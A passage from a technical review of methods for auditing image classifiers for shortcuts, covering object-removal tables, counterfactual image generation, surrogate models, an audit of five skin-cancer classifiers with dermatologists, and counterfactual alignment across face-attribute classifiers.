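An auditor can also remove one object at a time from a picture, rather than generate a new one, and record when the label changes. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (Hinns and Martens, 2024) uses one model to divide each picture into named segments, such as "grass" or "person", then blurs or replaces each segment in turn. It counts how often editing a segment with a given name changes the classifier's label. The classifier only has to return labels, and a picture with eight segments takes nine queries, including one for the original.

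They tested this by adding watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures and training a classifier to distinguish horses from zebras. Removing the watermark changed the label in only 1.2% of all the pictures, less than removing trees (5.3%) or grass (4.6%). But few of the pictures had a watermark. Among those where the software found one, removing it changed the label in 24.5%, the highest share for any segment.

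An auditor who did not know about the planted watermark might still have missed it. Banners came second at 23.8%, followed by rocks at 21.7% and sand at 21.2%, none of which had been planted. The comparison was also uneven, because Hinns and Martens filled in the watermarks with a generator but blurred the other segments. Their general segmentation model recognises 133 kinds of object, but not watermarks. They had to prompt another model with "watermark", so the method was a targeted test for this feature.

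Removing a shortcut can have little effect even if the classifier relies on it, because the object itself is still in the picture. The classifier still predicted "horse" for three quarters of the watermarked horse pictures after the watermark was removed. Adding the watermark to pictures of zebras would have tested whether it could make the classifier predict "horse" despite the visible zebra. Boreiko and colleagues ran this kind of test with the apples.

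Hinns and Martens also used a generator to replace the water around rowing boats with grass. An ordinary ResNet-50 then changed its label for about 70% of the water segments. The classifier may therefore rely on water to recognise boats, but the generator sometimes altered the rowers' faces or wrote text on the grass. Replacing the water with other water would have shown how many labels change because of the generator alone.

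### Edits without a generator

The main method in the September 2026 paper by Kelly and colleagues does not use a generator. It starts from scans that the classifier labels as showing a tumour. For each scan, the software covers different combinations of regions and queries the classifier each time until it finds a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the label "tumour". In the stricter version, covering those pixels must also remove the label.

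To edit a scan that the classifier considers healthy, the method finds the most similar tumour scan and lists the pixel values in its decisive region. It places a small rectangle on the healthy scan and moves the pixels inside it step by step towards values on that list, querying the classifier after each step. If the label never changes, it tries a larger rectangle. Kelly and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of copying the decisive region itself instead, but found that this replaced much more of the picture, including entire skin lesions in a second set of images.

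With the more demanding version, the method changed the label for 85% of 560 brain scans while staying close to the original, as measured by software that approximates human judgements of similarity. The diffusion model also changed labels, but its images were much further from the originals. On 277 skin images, the method changed the label for 67%, but the GAN, the diffusion model and simple copying all outperformed it when larger changes were allowed.

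Kelly and colleagues give formulas for how the number of queries grows but don't report actual counts. Editing one scan takes at most one query for each combination of rectangle size and listed pixel value, so ten sizes and 200 values would take up to 2,000 queries. Finding the decisive regions beforehand takes many more queries, so the method is far more expensive than segment removal for anyone who pays per query.

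Its edits can also be hard to interpret. They need not look realistic, because the researchers want to show what the classifier accepts as a tumour, even if no doctor would. If altering a rectangle changes the label, that shows where the classifier has a weakness, but it may not show whether the classifier responded to the brightness, the edges or some pattern that people cannot see.

### From an open model to a closed one

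An auditor who can only query a classifier can still use gradients by searching a surrogate model first. The auditor finds a candidate shortcut on the surrogate, adds it to or removes it from real photographs, and submits both versions to the closed classifier. Boreiko and colleagues did essentially this when they searched the robust ResNet-50 and then tested the watermark on two other classifiers, though those were also open. This test takes two queries per photograph and, for a watermark, needs no generator. Adding a third version with a different agency's watermark would test whether any text has the same effect.

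If the closed classifier predicts "granny smith" significantly more often with the iStockphoto watermark than with the other one, then it responds to that watermark in photographs like these, even if the surrogate imitates the classifier poorly. The result wouldn't show where the shortcut came from, since the auditor can't inspect the training images. It also wouldn't show how many mistakes the shortcut causes in practice, which depends on how many customers submit watermarked pictures.

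An auditor learns much less from a negative result. If an auditor tests 500 random photographs and no label changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. The ordinary ResNet-50 gained about 19 wrong "granny smith" labels among 30,000 pictures, a rate of 0.06%. At that rate, an auditor testing 500 photographs would have a 73% chance of seeing no change, even though the classifier has the shortcut. Access to scores would help, and so would photographs of green peppers and pears.

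Even a large, well-designed test with a negative result rules out only the shortcut it tested. Surrogates are most useful for finding shortcuts that come from shared training data, as the watermark did. A classifier trained on a company's private photographs may have shortcuts that no public model has.

Adversarial patterns sometimes fool several classifiers, so an auditor who skips the real photographs and sends the surrogate's edited pictures straight to the closed classifier could be misled. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) tries to screen out such patterns by training a second classifier from scratch to imitate the first, and counts an edit as non-adversarial only if it changes the answers of both. But in later tests, a gradient method called SCE passed a version of this check for 96.5% of faces, although it often painted meaningless masks and textures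 on them. Pasting a watermark onto an ordinary photograph avoids this problem because the auditor knows exactly what changed.

### Faster edits that change one concept at a time

Those later tests come from *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026). Its method, DiDAE, automates much of the surrogate approach. DiDAE uses a public image model that turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a public "dictionary" of 6,144 directions in which that list can change. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one concept, such as graffiti.

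DiDAE queries the classifier on many pictures and fits a simple formula that predicts the classifier's scores from the dictionary. Fitting sets most of the formula's weights to zero, which leaves a short list of directions that may matter. For each of these, DiDAE moves a picture as far along the direction as any real picture in the data goes. If the formula predicts a new label, a diffusion model draws the edited picture and DiDAE submits it to the real classifier. An edit counts only if the classifier's label changes and the intended concept has changed in the right way.

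Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats and planted a shortcut, the jet of water that a fireboat sprays. The surrogate formula predicted 444 label changes for the water jet and 309 for a direction automatically named "hertfordshire", so an auditor who trusted it would have pursued both. After a check with the real classifier, 92 changes remained for the water jet and only 4 for "hertfordshire".

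The method is fast because it needs no gradients and doesn't run a separate search for each image. On celebrity faces, it made about 14 edits per second, while DiME, ACE and SCE each took between 30 and 50 seconds per edit. On microscope images of tissue, it made only about one edit every three seconds. It was also less reliable than SCE on the faces, where 59% of its edits passed the check for adversarial patterns.

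For everyday photographs, the image model, the dictionary and the diffusion model are all public, so an outsider would need only suitable pictures and the classifier's scores. This would take one query for each picture and one for each edit that DiDAE generates. However, Bender and colleagues tested only classifiers they had trained themselves.

One of these distinguished freight cars from passenger cars in ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no planted shortcut. DiDAE found that the classifier relied on graffiti, which earlier researchers had reported for freight cars, and on rail tracks, which nobody had reported. The evidence for the tracks is mixed. The edits often redrew the whole scene instead of adding rails, and many showed a view down an empty track, which the classifier labelled "freight car". In real photographs with tracks, the classifier misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars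 and 1 of 17 passenger cars. An auditor could test this further without a generator by submitting real photographs of empty tracks and counting how often the classifier labels them "freight car".

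## Five skin cancer classifiers examined by dermatologists

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023) audits five skin cancer classifiers, including two phone apps for the public, even though developers of medical products often keep the weights private. For each classifier, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues trained a generator to make pictures of skin look more benign or more malignant to that classifier, and two dermatologists recorded what had changed.

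*Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the study in December 2023. DeGrave's doctoral dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), gives a revised account with additional tests and limitations. The audit used pictures of melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, and of harmless growths that resemble it, such as moles.

### How the researchers obtained the classifiers

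| Classifier | What it is | How the researchers obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a 2017 academic classifier, famous for performing about as well as dermatologists | Other researchers had retrained it on the original data and published the weights |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic classifier with a later version approved for use in Europe | Its developers had published the weights |
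| Scanoma | Phone app | They extracted the weights from the Android installation file |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Phone app | They extracted the weights from the Android installation file |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller version of the classifier that won a 2020 melanoma competition | They trained it themselves on the winner's training data |

The method uses gradients, so it requires access to a classifier's weights. ModelDerm's developers declined to share the weights of their latest version because they planned to commercialise it, so the audit covers the 2018 version instead of the one approved in Europe. The developers of other well-known classifiers also declined. A developer could therefore avoid the audit by withholding the weights, and the results can't be used to judge the classifiers that were left out.

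Both apps included the classifier in the installation file, so the researchers did not need the app makers' cooperation. If an app had sent its pictures to a company's server instead, the researchers would have had only query access.

Even with the weights, the researchers needed extra work to get gradients. Scanoma's network rounds its numbers to run faster on phones, and rounding has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with an approximation that has one. On 1,000 test pictures, their copy's scores correlated with the original's at 0.99. For ModelDerm, they had to approximate a step that adjusts the picture's contrast, and the correlation was 0.96. They reproduced SSCD's network exactly but changed how pictures are cropped. The app asks the user to draw a box around the lesion, while the researchers always used the centre of the picture. Scores from the centre crop correlated at 0.92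 with scores from a simulated user's box, so the findings for SSCD apply a little less directly to the app itself.

SIIM-ISIC is a surrogate for the competition winner, which combined 90 networks and ran each on eight flipped or rotated copies of a picture, for a total of 720 runs per prediction. DeGrave and colleagues instead trained three similar networks on smaller pictures. Their version's AUC, the chance that it scores a random melanoma higher than a random harmless lesion, was 96.6%, compared with 98.5% for the winner and 50% for guessing. The two versions perform similarly but may rely on different features, and the researchers do not present their results as findings about the winner.

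The researchers edited pictures from two public collections. The first set was 20,260 dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive, mostly of light skin. Doctors take these images through an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers. The second set was 889 ordinary photographs from Fitzpatrick17k, which show a wider range of skin tones. Only the makers of the two apps know what data the apps were trained on, but the generators didn't need that data, only suitable pictures.

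None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on a third collection, which could not have been in any of their training data. It contains 282 pictures of lesions with a diagnosis confirmed under the microscope. Doctors tend to remove the lesions they are unsure about, so these lesions were probably harder to classify than average.

### Training a generator for each classifier

DeGrave and colleagues adapted a method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, which trains a generator G to edit pictures for one particular classifier. The generator receives a picture x and a target c, which is one of ten ranges for the classifier's score, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. Training minimises

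L_GAN + 3 · L_rec + L_f

The term L_f measures how far the classifier's score for the edited picture is from the middle of the target range. Computing how to reduce it requires the classifier's gradients. L_GAN rewards realism, as judged by a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish real pictures from generated ones. The remaining term keeps the edited picture related to the original:

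L_rec = ‖x − G(x, b)‖₁ + ‖x − G(G(x, c), b)‖₁

Here b is the range that contains the classifier's score for the original picture, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values. The first term is small if the generator returns the picture unchanged when the target range is b. The second is small if the generator can edit the picture and then restore it. The original method gave L_rec a weight of 100, but the researchers lowered it to 3 because the edits were too faint to see with a weight of 100.

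For the audit, each generator produced two versions of each picture, a "benign" one for the lowest score range and a "malignant" one for the highest. In one example, Scanoma scored the original at 0.82, the benign version at 0.08 and the malignant version at 0.94. The benign version had lighter, more even pigment and fewer brown spots on the surrounding skin. As in Joo and Kärkkäinen's face audit, comparing generated versions with each other cancels out any flaw they all share.

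The researchers also changed the discriminator. In the original method, it compares an edited picture with real pictures in the same score range. If most high-scoring pictures happened to include a ruler, adding one would make an edited picture look more convincing, even if the classifier ignored rulers. TIME's learned words have the same weakness. The new discriminator compares edited pictures with real pictures of every score, so adding a ruler no longer helps.

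To test this, DeGrave and colleagues trained a classifier on ordinary skin images, then added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image used to train the generator. The classifier had never seen the dot, so it was unlikely to use it. The generator changed the dot between the benign and malignant versions with the original discriminator, but not with the new one.

The researchers' test does not fully support their conclusion that every feature that differs between the two versions matters to the classifier. The new discriminator does not reward adding irrelevant features, but L_rec only requires that edits be reversible, so the generator is not penalized for side changes it can undo. A dot in the corner is also easy to leave alone because it is separate from everything else in the picture. Pigment, redness and lighting overlap, so a generator may be unable to change one without changing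 another.

The researchers needed ten generators, one for each pairing of the five classifiers and two collections. Each took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card. When they retrained a generator for Scanoma from scratch, its counterfactuals changed the same main features as before.

### What the dermatologists recorded

The researchers discarded pairs in which both versions fell on the same side of the classifier's decision threshold, and pairs in which either dermatologist saw obvious flaws. They kept a picture only if its edits passed for all five classifiers. This left 92 ordinary photographs, and they added 100 dermoscopic images that had passed the same checks. The 192 pictures gave 960 pairs. Using the same pictures makes the classifiers easier to compare, but the results apply only to pictures that all the generators could edit well.

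The dermatologists worked independently and did not know which classifier a pair came from or which version was meant to be malignant. For each pair, they said which version looked more like a melanoma, then described every difference they noticed and its direction. At first they used their own words. After each dermatologist had assessed 100 pairs, the researchers grouped similar phrases into a list, so that "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" became one feature. The dermatologists could then choose from the list or type something new. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so each dermatologist would have needed about 24 hours for all 960.

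The search in this procedure is open-ended, and the experts who described the edits knew which differences mattered medically. The researchers also tried three kinds of saliency map on the same classifiers, but learned only that the classifiers seemed to focus on the lesion.

The table lists the main findings. The last column gives the version in which the feature was more pronounced.

| Feature | Where the dermatologists recorded it | Version |
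|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Every classifier, in most pairs, and more often than any other feature | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Every classifier | Usually malignant |
| Darker surrounding skin | Every classifier on ordinary photographs, most often SIIM-ISIC | Malignant |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Most classifiers on dermoscopic images, with a maximum of 42% of pairs for SIIM-ISIC | Benign for DeepDerm, malignant for Scanoma |
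| More hair on the surrounding skin | Several classifiers | Usually benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant on photographs |
| More prominent skin grooves | Scanoma and ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, rarely the others | Benign |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Several classifiers | Depended on the classifier |

Dermatologists also treat dark pigment and multiple colours as warning signs, so these results suggest the classifiers learned something medically relevant. The classifiers agreed less about the surrounding skin. If hair or pinkness were a real sign of melanoma, it should shift all of their predictions in the same direction.

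ModelDerm differed most from the others. On dermoscopic images, the dermatologists disagreed with it more often than chance would predict about which version of an image looked more malignant. This may be because its developers trained it only on ordinary photographs. The dermatologists agreed most with Scanoma, but other classifiers were more accurate, so agreement with dermatologists about the edits is not a good measure of accuracy.

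The pairs can also suggest why a classifier made a particular mistake. ModelDerm missed one melanoma, and the version it classified as malignant had lighter pigment, more redness and less hair on the surrounding skin. Dermatologists would not normally take lighter pigment as a sign of melanoma. Scanoma classified a harmless lesion as malignant partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. But some mistakes were reasonable. Another harmless lesion that Scanoma classified as malignant had dark, irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the research team said they would have biopsied it.

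Whether a classifier should use the surrounding skin is a medical question, and the answer can change. DeGrave and colleagues pointed out that brown spots may indicate sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, but that no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma mentions them. The dissertation cites a later study that found sun damage more often around melanomas than around harmless moles. This makes brown spots look less like a shortcut, although it does not explain why some classifiers treat them as a sign that a lesion is benign. Hair and skin grooves may indicate the patient's age or the part of the body. A pink tint is easier to judge, since it can come from the lighting or the camera.

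### Recolouring real images

The two versions of a picture usually differ in several ways. If the malignant version has a darker lesion and pinker skin, the pair does not show how much each difference contributed to the change in score. The researchers therefore wanted to change one feature at a time in real images. They knew of no reliable way to do this for most features, such as irregular pigment networks, but they could change an image's colour with a simple formula.

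They converted each of the 20,260 dermoscopic images to a format that separates colour from brightness, then shifted the colour by a fixed amount towards one hue after another, including pink. For every hue, they calculated the average change in each classifier's score.

The results matched the direction the dermatologists had recorded. DeepDerm gave pinker images lower melanoma scores, and Scanoma gave them higher ones. The largest average change for any classifier and hue was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, enough to change the label for many lesions near the threshold. DeGrave repeated the test with two other colour formulas and got similar results.

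This is strong evidence that the classifiers respond to colour balance, because the test used real images and no generator. However, the dermatologists had recorded pinker *surrounding skin*, while the formula also tinted the lesion. The test supports the researchers' interpretation that the generator had changed the colour of the whole picture, but it does not show that the classifiers use the surrounding skin. It also does not confirm the findings about hair, grooves or brown spots, which still depend on the generators.

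Recolouring requires only the ability to query a classifier and see its scores, so an outsider could use it on a classifier whose weights are secret. For some other features, an auditor can change the skin itself. DeGrave describes an earlier study in which researchers compared the outputs of a skin cancer classifier approved in Europe before and after marking patients' skin with surgical ink, and found that it relied partly on the ink. An auditor could test for reliance on hair in a similar way, by photographing the same lesion before and after shaving the skin around it.

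### Darker skin or darker pictures

Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in the ordinary photographs, and the malignant version always had the darker skin. If this reflects skin tone, people with darker skin would tend to get higher melanoma scores for the same lesion. Earlier research had found that dermatology classifiers perform worse on dark skin.

The edits cannot show whether skin tone was responsible. In some pairs, all the skin was darker, which could mean a different skin tone, dimmer lighting or a different camera setting. In others, only the edge of the lesion or an area already in shadow was darker. Nothing required the generator to separate skin tone from lighting or camera settings, since all three can darken the same pixels.

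DeGrave tried to separate the effects of lighting and skin tone by changing the brightness of real photographs. Unlike the colour tests, the brightness tests gave very different results depending on the formula. Multiplying the red, green and blue values changed the average scores by up to 0.12. Adding a constant to the perceived lightness changed them by up to 0.06, and multiplying the lightness in a newer colour format changed them by up to 0.21. The ranking of the classifiers also varied. Even consistent results would not have separated the two effects, because darkening a picture of light skin does not reproduce the appearance of dark skin. Photographing the same lesions under different lights would measure the effect of lighting while keeping skin tone constant.

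Lighting could also put people with dark skin at a disadvantage. DeGrave and colleagues note that camera makers have often designed for light skin, so photographs of dark skin are more likely to have poor exposure or colour. A classifier that responds only to exposure could then make more mistakes on dark skin. A direct response to skin tone would affect patients similarly, but better photographs could fix only the exposure problem.

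### What the annotations can miss

The features recorded most often are not necessarily the ones with the strongest effect. The pink tint appeared more often in SIIM-ISIC's pairs than in any other classifier's, but DeepDerm responded most strongly to recolouring. How often a feature is recorded also depends on how many pictures it is relevant to, how easily the generator can change it and how easily a person can see the change. A faint edit with a large effect on the score might rarely be recorded.

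The two dermatologists usually agreed on which features changed and in which direction, but not on how often, so DeGrave warns against comparing the frequencies in detail. Other experts might also have noticed different features or grouped them differently.

The dermatologists could only record what they could put into words. Classifiers can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which is hard for eye doctors, and researchers have struggled to explain how the classifiers do it. A skin classifier might also use a pattern that is hard to explain, and the dermatologists could see it without recognising it as a feature. They might then attribute the change in score to the darker pigment they did notice.

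A feature's absence from the results is weak evidence that a classifier ignores it, because the generators were unlikely to change some features. They were trained on ordinary skin pictures, so they would rarely add or remove something as unusual as stitches. DeGrave suspects that they were bad at changing the size of a lesion, because related generators have trouble with large changes of shape. The method also does not show whether features interact, for example whether hair matters only when the lesion is pale.

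### An expert panel for eight medical tasks

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) used a similar combination of generated edits and expert judgement on eight tasks. They trained their own classifiers on chest X-rays and photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye. Some tasks, such as recognising cataracts, were familiar to doctors, but others, such as detecting high blood sugar from a photograph of the eye, were not.

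Their generator, StylEx, describes each picture with many numbers. The software raises and lowers one number at a time and records how the classifier's prediction changes. It selects the numbers that most often move the prediction by more than 0.15. This gives better evidence about individual features than DeGrave's pairs do, because each edit has its own measured effect. But one number can still control several visible features. The software also discards numbers that push the prediction in opposite directions, which makes the results easier to interpret but could hide a feature whose effect varies between patients.

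A panel of doctors, social scientists and machine learning engineers then discussed what each edit showed and why it might affect the prediction. The edits for cataracts included the spoke-shaped clouding that eye doctors look for, which suggests the method can find real medical features.

The most striking shortcut was in a classifier that predicted low levels of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Editing a photo to thicken the eyeliner made the classifier more likely to predict a low level. The same edit also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female, and low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age. The panel concluded that the classifier was probably using make-up as a clue to the patient's sex and age. An outsider with only query access could test this by photographing the same people with and without eyeliner and comparing the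 predictions.

Other findings made sense only to people who knew how the data had been collected. A thicker pale ring around the cornea made the classifier less likely to predict high blood sugar, even though the ring becomes more common with age and blood sugar tends to rise with age too. The pictures came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which referred the sickest patients elsewhere. The panel suggested that the older patients who remained were unusually healthy.

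Such explanations are hypotheses, and an expert panel can often explain an effect in either direction. When a classifier predicted race from chest X-rays, a higher collarbone made it less likely to predict that the patient was Black. The panel had expected the opposite, because a high collarbone is typical of X-rays taken at a hospital bedside and Black patients are hospitalised at higher rates. It then pointed out that white patients made up a larger share of the bedside X-rays in this dataset. This explanation may be correct, but retraining the classifier on data without the imbalance would be a good test. Lang and colleagues say that their method does not establish causes and that the experts could not interpret some of the edits.

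They also expected StylEx to have difficulty with ordinary photographs of skin, because the background, lighting and camera angle vary so much. The generators in the skin cancer audit did learn to edit such photographs, though only 92 of them passed all the checks.

### How classifiers recognise sex and race

A diagnostic classifier can rely on sex or race only if the image contains information about it. In *DREAM*, Gadgil, DeGrave and colleagues (2025) investigated where this information comes from. They trained one classifier to predict race from chest X-rays and another to predict sex from dermoscopic images. The AUC was about 96% for race and 78% for sex, although doctors find both tasks difficult.

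To find out which image features the sex classifier used, the researchers grouped similar images and compared the group with the most images predicted to be male to the one with the most predicted to be female. Hair was much more common in the first group. They also used a generator to alter random skin images so that the classifier confidently labelled them male or female.

They then estimated how far the features they had identified could explain the classifiers' performance. Their technique, "removal via balancing", weights the test images so that a feature becomes equally common in both groups. Suppose that 60 of 100 images of men show hair, but only 20 of 100 images of women do. Men then make up three quarters of the 80 images with hair, and women one quarter. Each image gets a weight of 1 divided by its sex's share, so the men's images get 4/3 and the women's get 4. Both sexes now have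 a total weight of 80 for images with hair. The same calculation for images without hair gives both a total of 120, so hair no longer predicts sex in the weighted images.

If the AUC falls after balancing, the feature, or something that goes with it, was helping the classifier. The share of performance explained is

(AUC before − AUC after) / (AUC before − 50%)

The features that Gadgil and colleagues identified explained about 42% of the performance for sex and 15% for race. By this formula, balancing reduced the AUC from 78% to about 66% for sex, and from 96% to about 89% for race. According to *AI alignment in medical imaging*, it is still unclear exactly how classifiers recognise demographic groups.

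These percentages do not measure how much the classifiers rely on each feature, because balancing hair also partly balances anything that tends to occur with it, such as the part of the body in the picture. An edit that changed only the hair would test its effect more directly. Balancing uses real images and needs only scores from the classifier, but the auditor must know each patient's sex or race and label the features in every image.

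A diagnostic classifier does not necessarily use sex just because sex can be recognised from an image, but Gadgil and colleagues showed that it can. They trained melanoma classifiers on data in which melanoma was more common in one sex, then tested them on data in which the pattern was reversed. The AUC fell by about 6% when the difference between the sexes was moderate, and performance collapsed when sex and melanoma were perfectly correlated.

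In the audit of five skin cancer classifiers, the benign version of a dermoscopic image usually had more hair, which is a clue to the patient's sex. A classifier that treats hair as a sign that a lesion is benign could therefore miss a larger share of melanomas in men than in women, even if it doesn't estimate sex. An auditor could check this by comparing the shares missed in men and women, then repeating the comparison among patients with similar amounts of hair.

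## Feeding one face classifier's counterfactuals to other classifiers

Describing edited pictures by eye is slow. At the pace of the dermatologists in the skin cancer audit, one person would need about 400 hours to describe 400 pairs for each of 40 classifiers. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, first posted in December 2023) uses other classifiers instead. The method edits a picture to lower one classifier's score, then records how the other classifiers' scores change. If an edit that lowers the "pointy nose" score also lowers the "smiling" score, the pointy-nose classifier may be relying on the smile.

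Their stated aim is to understand black-box classifiers without access to the training data, though making the edits requires gradients.

### Making the edits with Latent Shift

The edits come from Latent Shift, a method that Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) introduced for chest X-rays in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*. It uses an autoencoder, a type of encoder-decoder, in which the encoder E turns a picture x into a list of numbers z₀ and the decoder D turns such a list back into a picture. Latent Shift computes how the classifier's score f_b would respond to a small change in each number, then moves all the numbers in the direction that lowers the score:

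z_λ = z₀ − λ · ∂f_b(D(z₀))/∂z

The counterfactual is the rebuilt picture D(z_λ), and λ controls the size of the change. The software adjusts λ in steps until the score has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari chose 0.6 because just crossing the 0.5 threshold did not always produce a reasonable counterfactual.

The autoencoder and the classifier train separately, so one autoencoder, unlike the generators in the skin cancer audit, can serve many classifiers. Latent Shift also takes only a few seconds per picture, because it computes the gradient once and then moves in a straight line. But that line may not lead to a low score. *ACAT* (2023) reports several medical images for which Latent Shift could not reach a low probability of a lesion, and adds that the method does not limit how far the picture can move from the original.

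The autoencoder also loses detail when it reconstructs a picture. When Cohen and colleagues reconstructed unedited chest X-rays with their autoencoder, the classifiers' scores fell by 0.12 on average for X-rays that showed the disease and by 0.04 for those that did not. Counterfactual alignment therefore compares the edited picture with an unedited reconstruction rather than the original. This keeps the lost detail from affecting the comparison, but the method cannot reveal whether a classifier relies on details that the autoencoder discards.

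Inspecting edits by eye is slow, and it may also fail to alert people to wrong predictions. In the same 2021 paper, two radiologists judged 240 predictions, half of them wrong, once with saliency maps and once with Latent Shift animations. The animations raised their confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points on a five-point scale but did not lower their confidence in wrong ones.

### Calculating relative change

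To compare two classifiers, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari divide the change in the second classifier's score, f₁, by the change in the first one's:

relative change = [f₁(D(z_λ)) − f₁(D(z₀))] / [f_b(D(z_λ)) − f_b(D(z₀))]

Suppose an edit lowers the score for "smiling" from 0.90 to 0.30, and the score for "mouth slightly open" falls from 0.70 to 0.40. The relative change is −0.30 / −0.60 = 0.5. A value of 1 means both scores fell by the same amount, 0 means the second score did not change, and −1 means it rose by as much as the first fell.

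The researchers tried correlation first, but it ignores the size of the change. If the open-mouth score had fallen only from 0.70 to 0.69, in step with the smile score, the correlation could still have been 1, while the relative change would have been about 0.02. But relative change becomes erratic when the first score barely moves, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

### Results for 40 face attributes

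The main experiment used 40 public classifiers, one for each attribute labeled in the CelebA photographs. The table shows some of the averages the paper reports for a set of test pictures. The third column comes from edits that lower the score for attribute A, and the last column from edits that lower the score for attribute B.

| Attribute A | Attribute B | Effect of editing A on B | Effect of editing B on A |
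|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | High cheekbones | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Pointy nose | Big nose | −0.86 | −0.42 |
| Attractive | Heavy make-up | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| Young | Male | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Male | Wearing lipstick | −0.39 | −0.41 |
| Male | Big nose | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Pointy nose | Smiling | 0.29 | 0.02 |

Many of the values make sense, since smiling raises the cheeks and a pointy nose is rarely big. Pairs whose relative change differs from their correlation in the data are more interesting for an audit. "Male" and "big nose" often go together, both in the labels and in the classifiers' scores, but the researchers found little alignment between them and concluded that the classifiers do not use the correlation. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" are only weakly correlated but showed high alignment, so the researchers concluded that the link came from the classifier.

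As with the negation words, correlation and use can differ, but these two pairs are weak examples because their values in the table are 0.24 and 0.29.

The researchers also support their method by noting that its results match intuition, which is risky because people can find a reason for almost any result. The first version of *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* described the link between "male" and "wearing lipstick" as one-way and called this intuitive, since lipstick is evidence about sex, while a lipstick classifier would look mainly at lip colour. In the final version, the values for the two directions are almost the same.

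Averages can also hide links that appear in only some pictures. The edit lowered the "rosy cheeks" score in two photographs of people with pointy noses, but it lowered the "smiling" score in only one of them. An auditor can sort thousands of pictures by relative change and look only at those where an unexpected link is strongest.

### Planting a shortcut

To test the method on a known shortcut, the researchers built a biased smile classifier by adding 0.3 times the score for "arched eyebrows" to the score for "smiling". They then edited one photograph using each classifier. The relative change for "arched eyebrows" was 0.01 with the original classifier and 0.97 with the biased one.

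A version of Wachter's search, run on the pixels of this photograph, lowered the biased classifier's score by adding small swirls to the face, but the eyebrow score did not change. Reading counterfactuals automatically therefore requires edits that change recognisable features.

Relative change measures how much the second attribute changed, which can be far more than its contribution to the first classifier's score. If the first classifier's score fell by 0.60, a relative change of 0.97 means that the eyebrow score fell by 0.58. Multiplying that by 0.3 gives 0.17, so the eyebrows account for only 29% of the fall and the smile accounts for the rest.

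This test was also easy, because the researchers detected the shortcut with the same eyebrow classifier they had used to plant it. The edit followed that classifier's gradient, so the classifier's score was almost bound to fall. A harder test would plant the shortcut with one eyebrow classifier and score the edits with another, trained on different pictures.

Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, came closer to this. They added a black dot to most of the chest X-rays that showed pneumonia and trained a separate classifier to detect the dot. When they edited X-rays to change an ordinary pneumonia classifier's prediction, the dot detector's score changed by 0.80 on average. With a classifier trained to resist the shortcut, it changed by only 0.12. The second result is a useful control because the generator learned from X-rays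 in which the dot went with the disease, so it might have added or removed dots whatever the classifier used. It mostly left them alone for the resistant classifier, which suggests that the ordinary classifier caused the larger change.

### Classifiers trained to resist shortcuts

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari also measured alignment before and after others had used three training methods to try to remove a shortcut. GroupDRO concentrates on the group with the most errors, such as waterbirds on land, and requires each picture's group label. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a classifier, then trains it again with more weight on the pictures it got wrong. FLAC penalizes the classifier when its internal features reflect a sensitive attribute.

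The AUC in the table is for pictures that reverse the usual pattern, such as blond men, so a classifier that relies on the shortcut should do badly on them. The researchers warn against comparing the two blond-hair experiments, because their training set-ups differed.

| Task and second classifier | Training | Relative change | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, read by a water classifier | Ordinary | 0.35 | 69% |
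| | GroupDRO | 0.25 | 92% |
| | JTT | 0.42 | 65% |
| Blond hair, read by a "male" classifier | Ordinary | −0.05 | 91% |
| | GroupDRO | 0.03 | 95% |
| Blond hair, second experiment | Ordinary | −0.08 | 77% |
| | FLAC | −0.04 | 93% |

In each experiment, the classifier with a relative change closer to zero also had the higher AUC, which is encouraging. JTT fits this pattern, since it moved the relative change further from zero and lowered the AUC. The paper's abstract lists JTT among the methods for which alignment detected a reduction in spurious correlations, but the results show an increase.

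However, the values are hard to interpret on their own. The GroupDRO bird classifier still had a relative change of 0.25, although it did well on birds with the wrong background. It may have used the background a little, or the water classifier, which was trained on the same pictures, may have learned to recognise waterbirds and responded to changes in the bird. The autoencoder may also have contributed. For the faces, it was trained partly on a high-resolution version of CelebA, so that experiment did not really test the method without the training data. For the birds, it was trained on a broad collection of photographs, and the researchers report that it had difficulty changing the relevant features.

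The second blond-hair experiment shows the opposite problem. The ordinary classifier's AUC of 77%, against 93% with FLAC, suggests that it relied substantially on features associated with sex. Yet its relative change was only −0.08, which an auditor without a better classifier for comparison might have dismissed. One likely reason is that darkening the hair is the easiest way to lower a blond-hair score, so little else had to change.

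### Other reasons for two scores to move together

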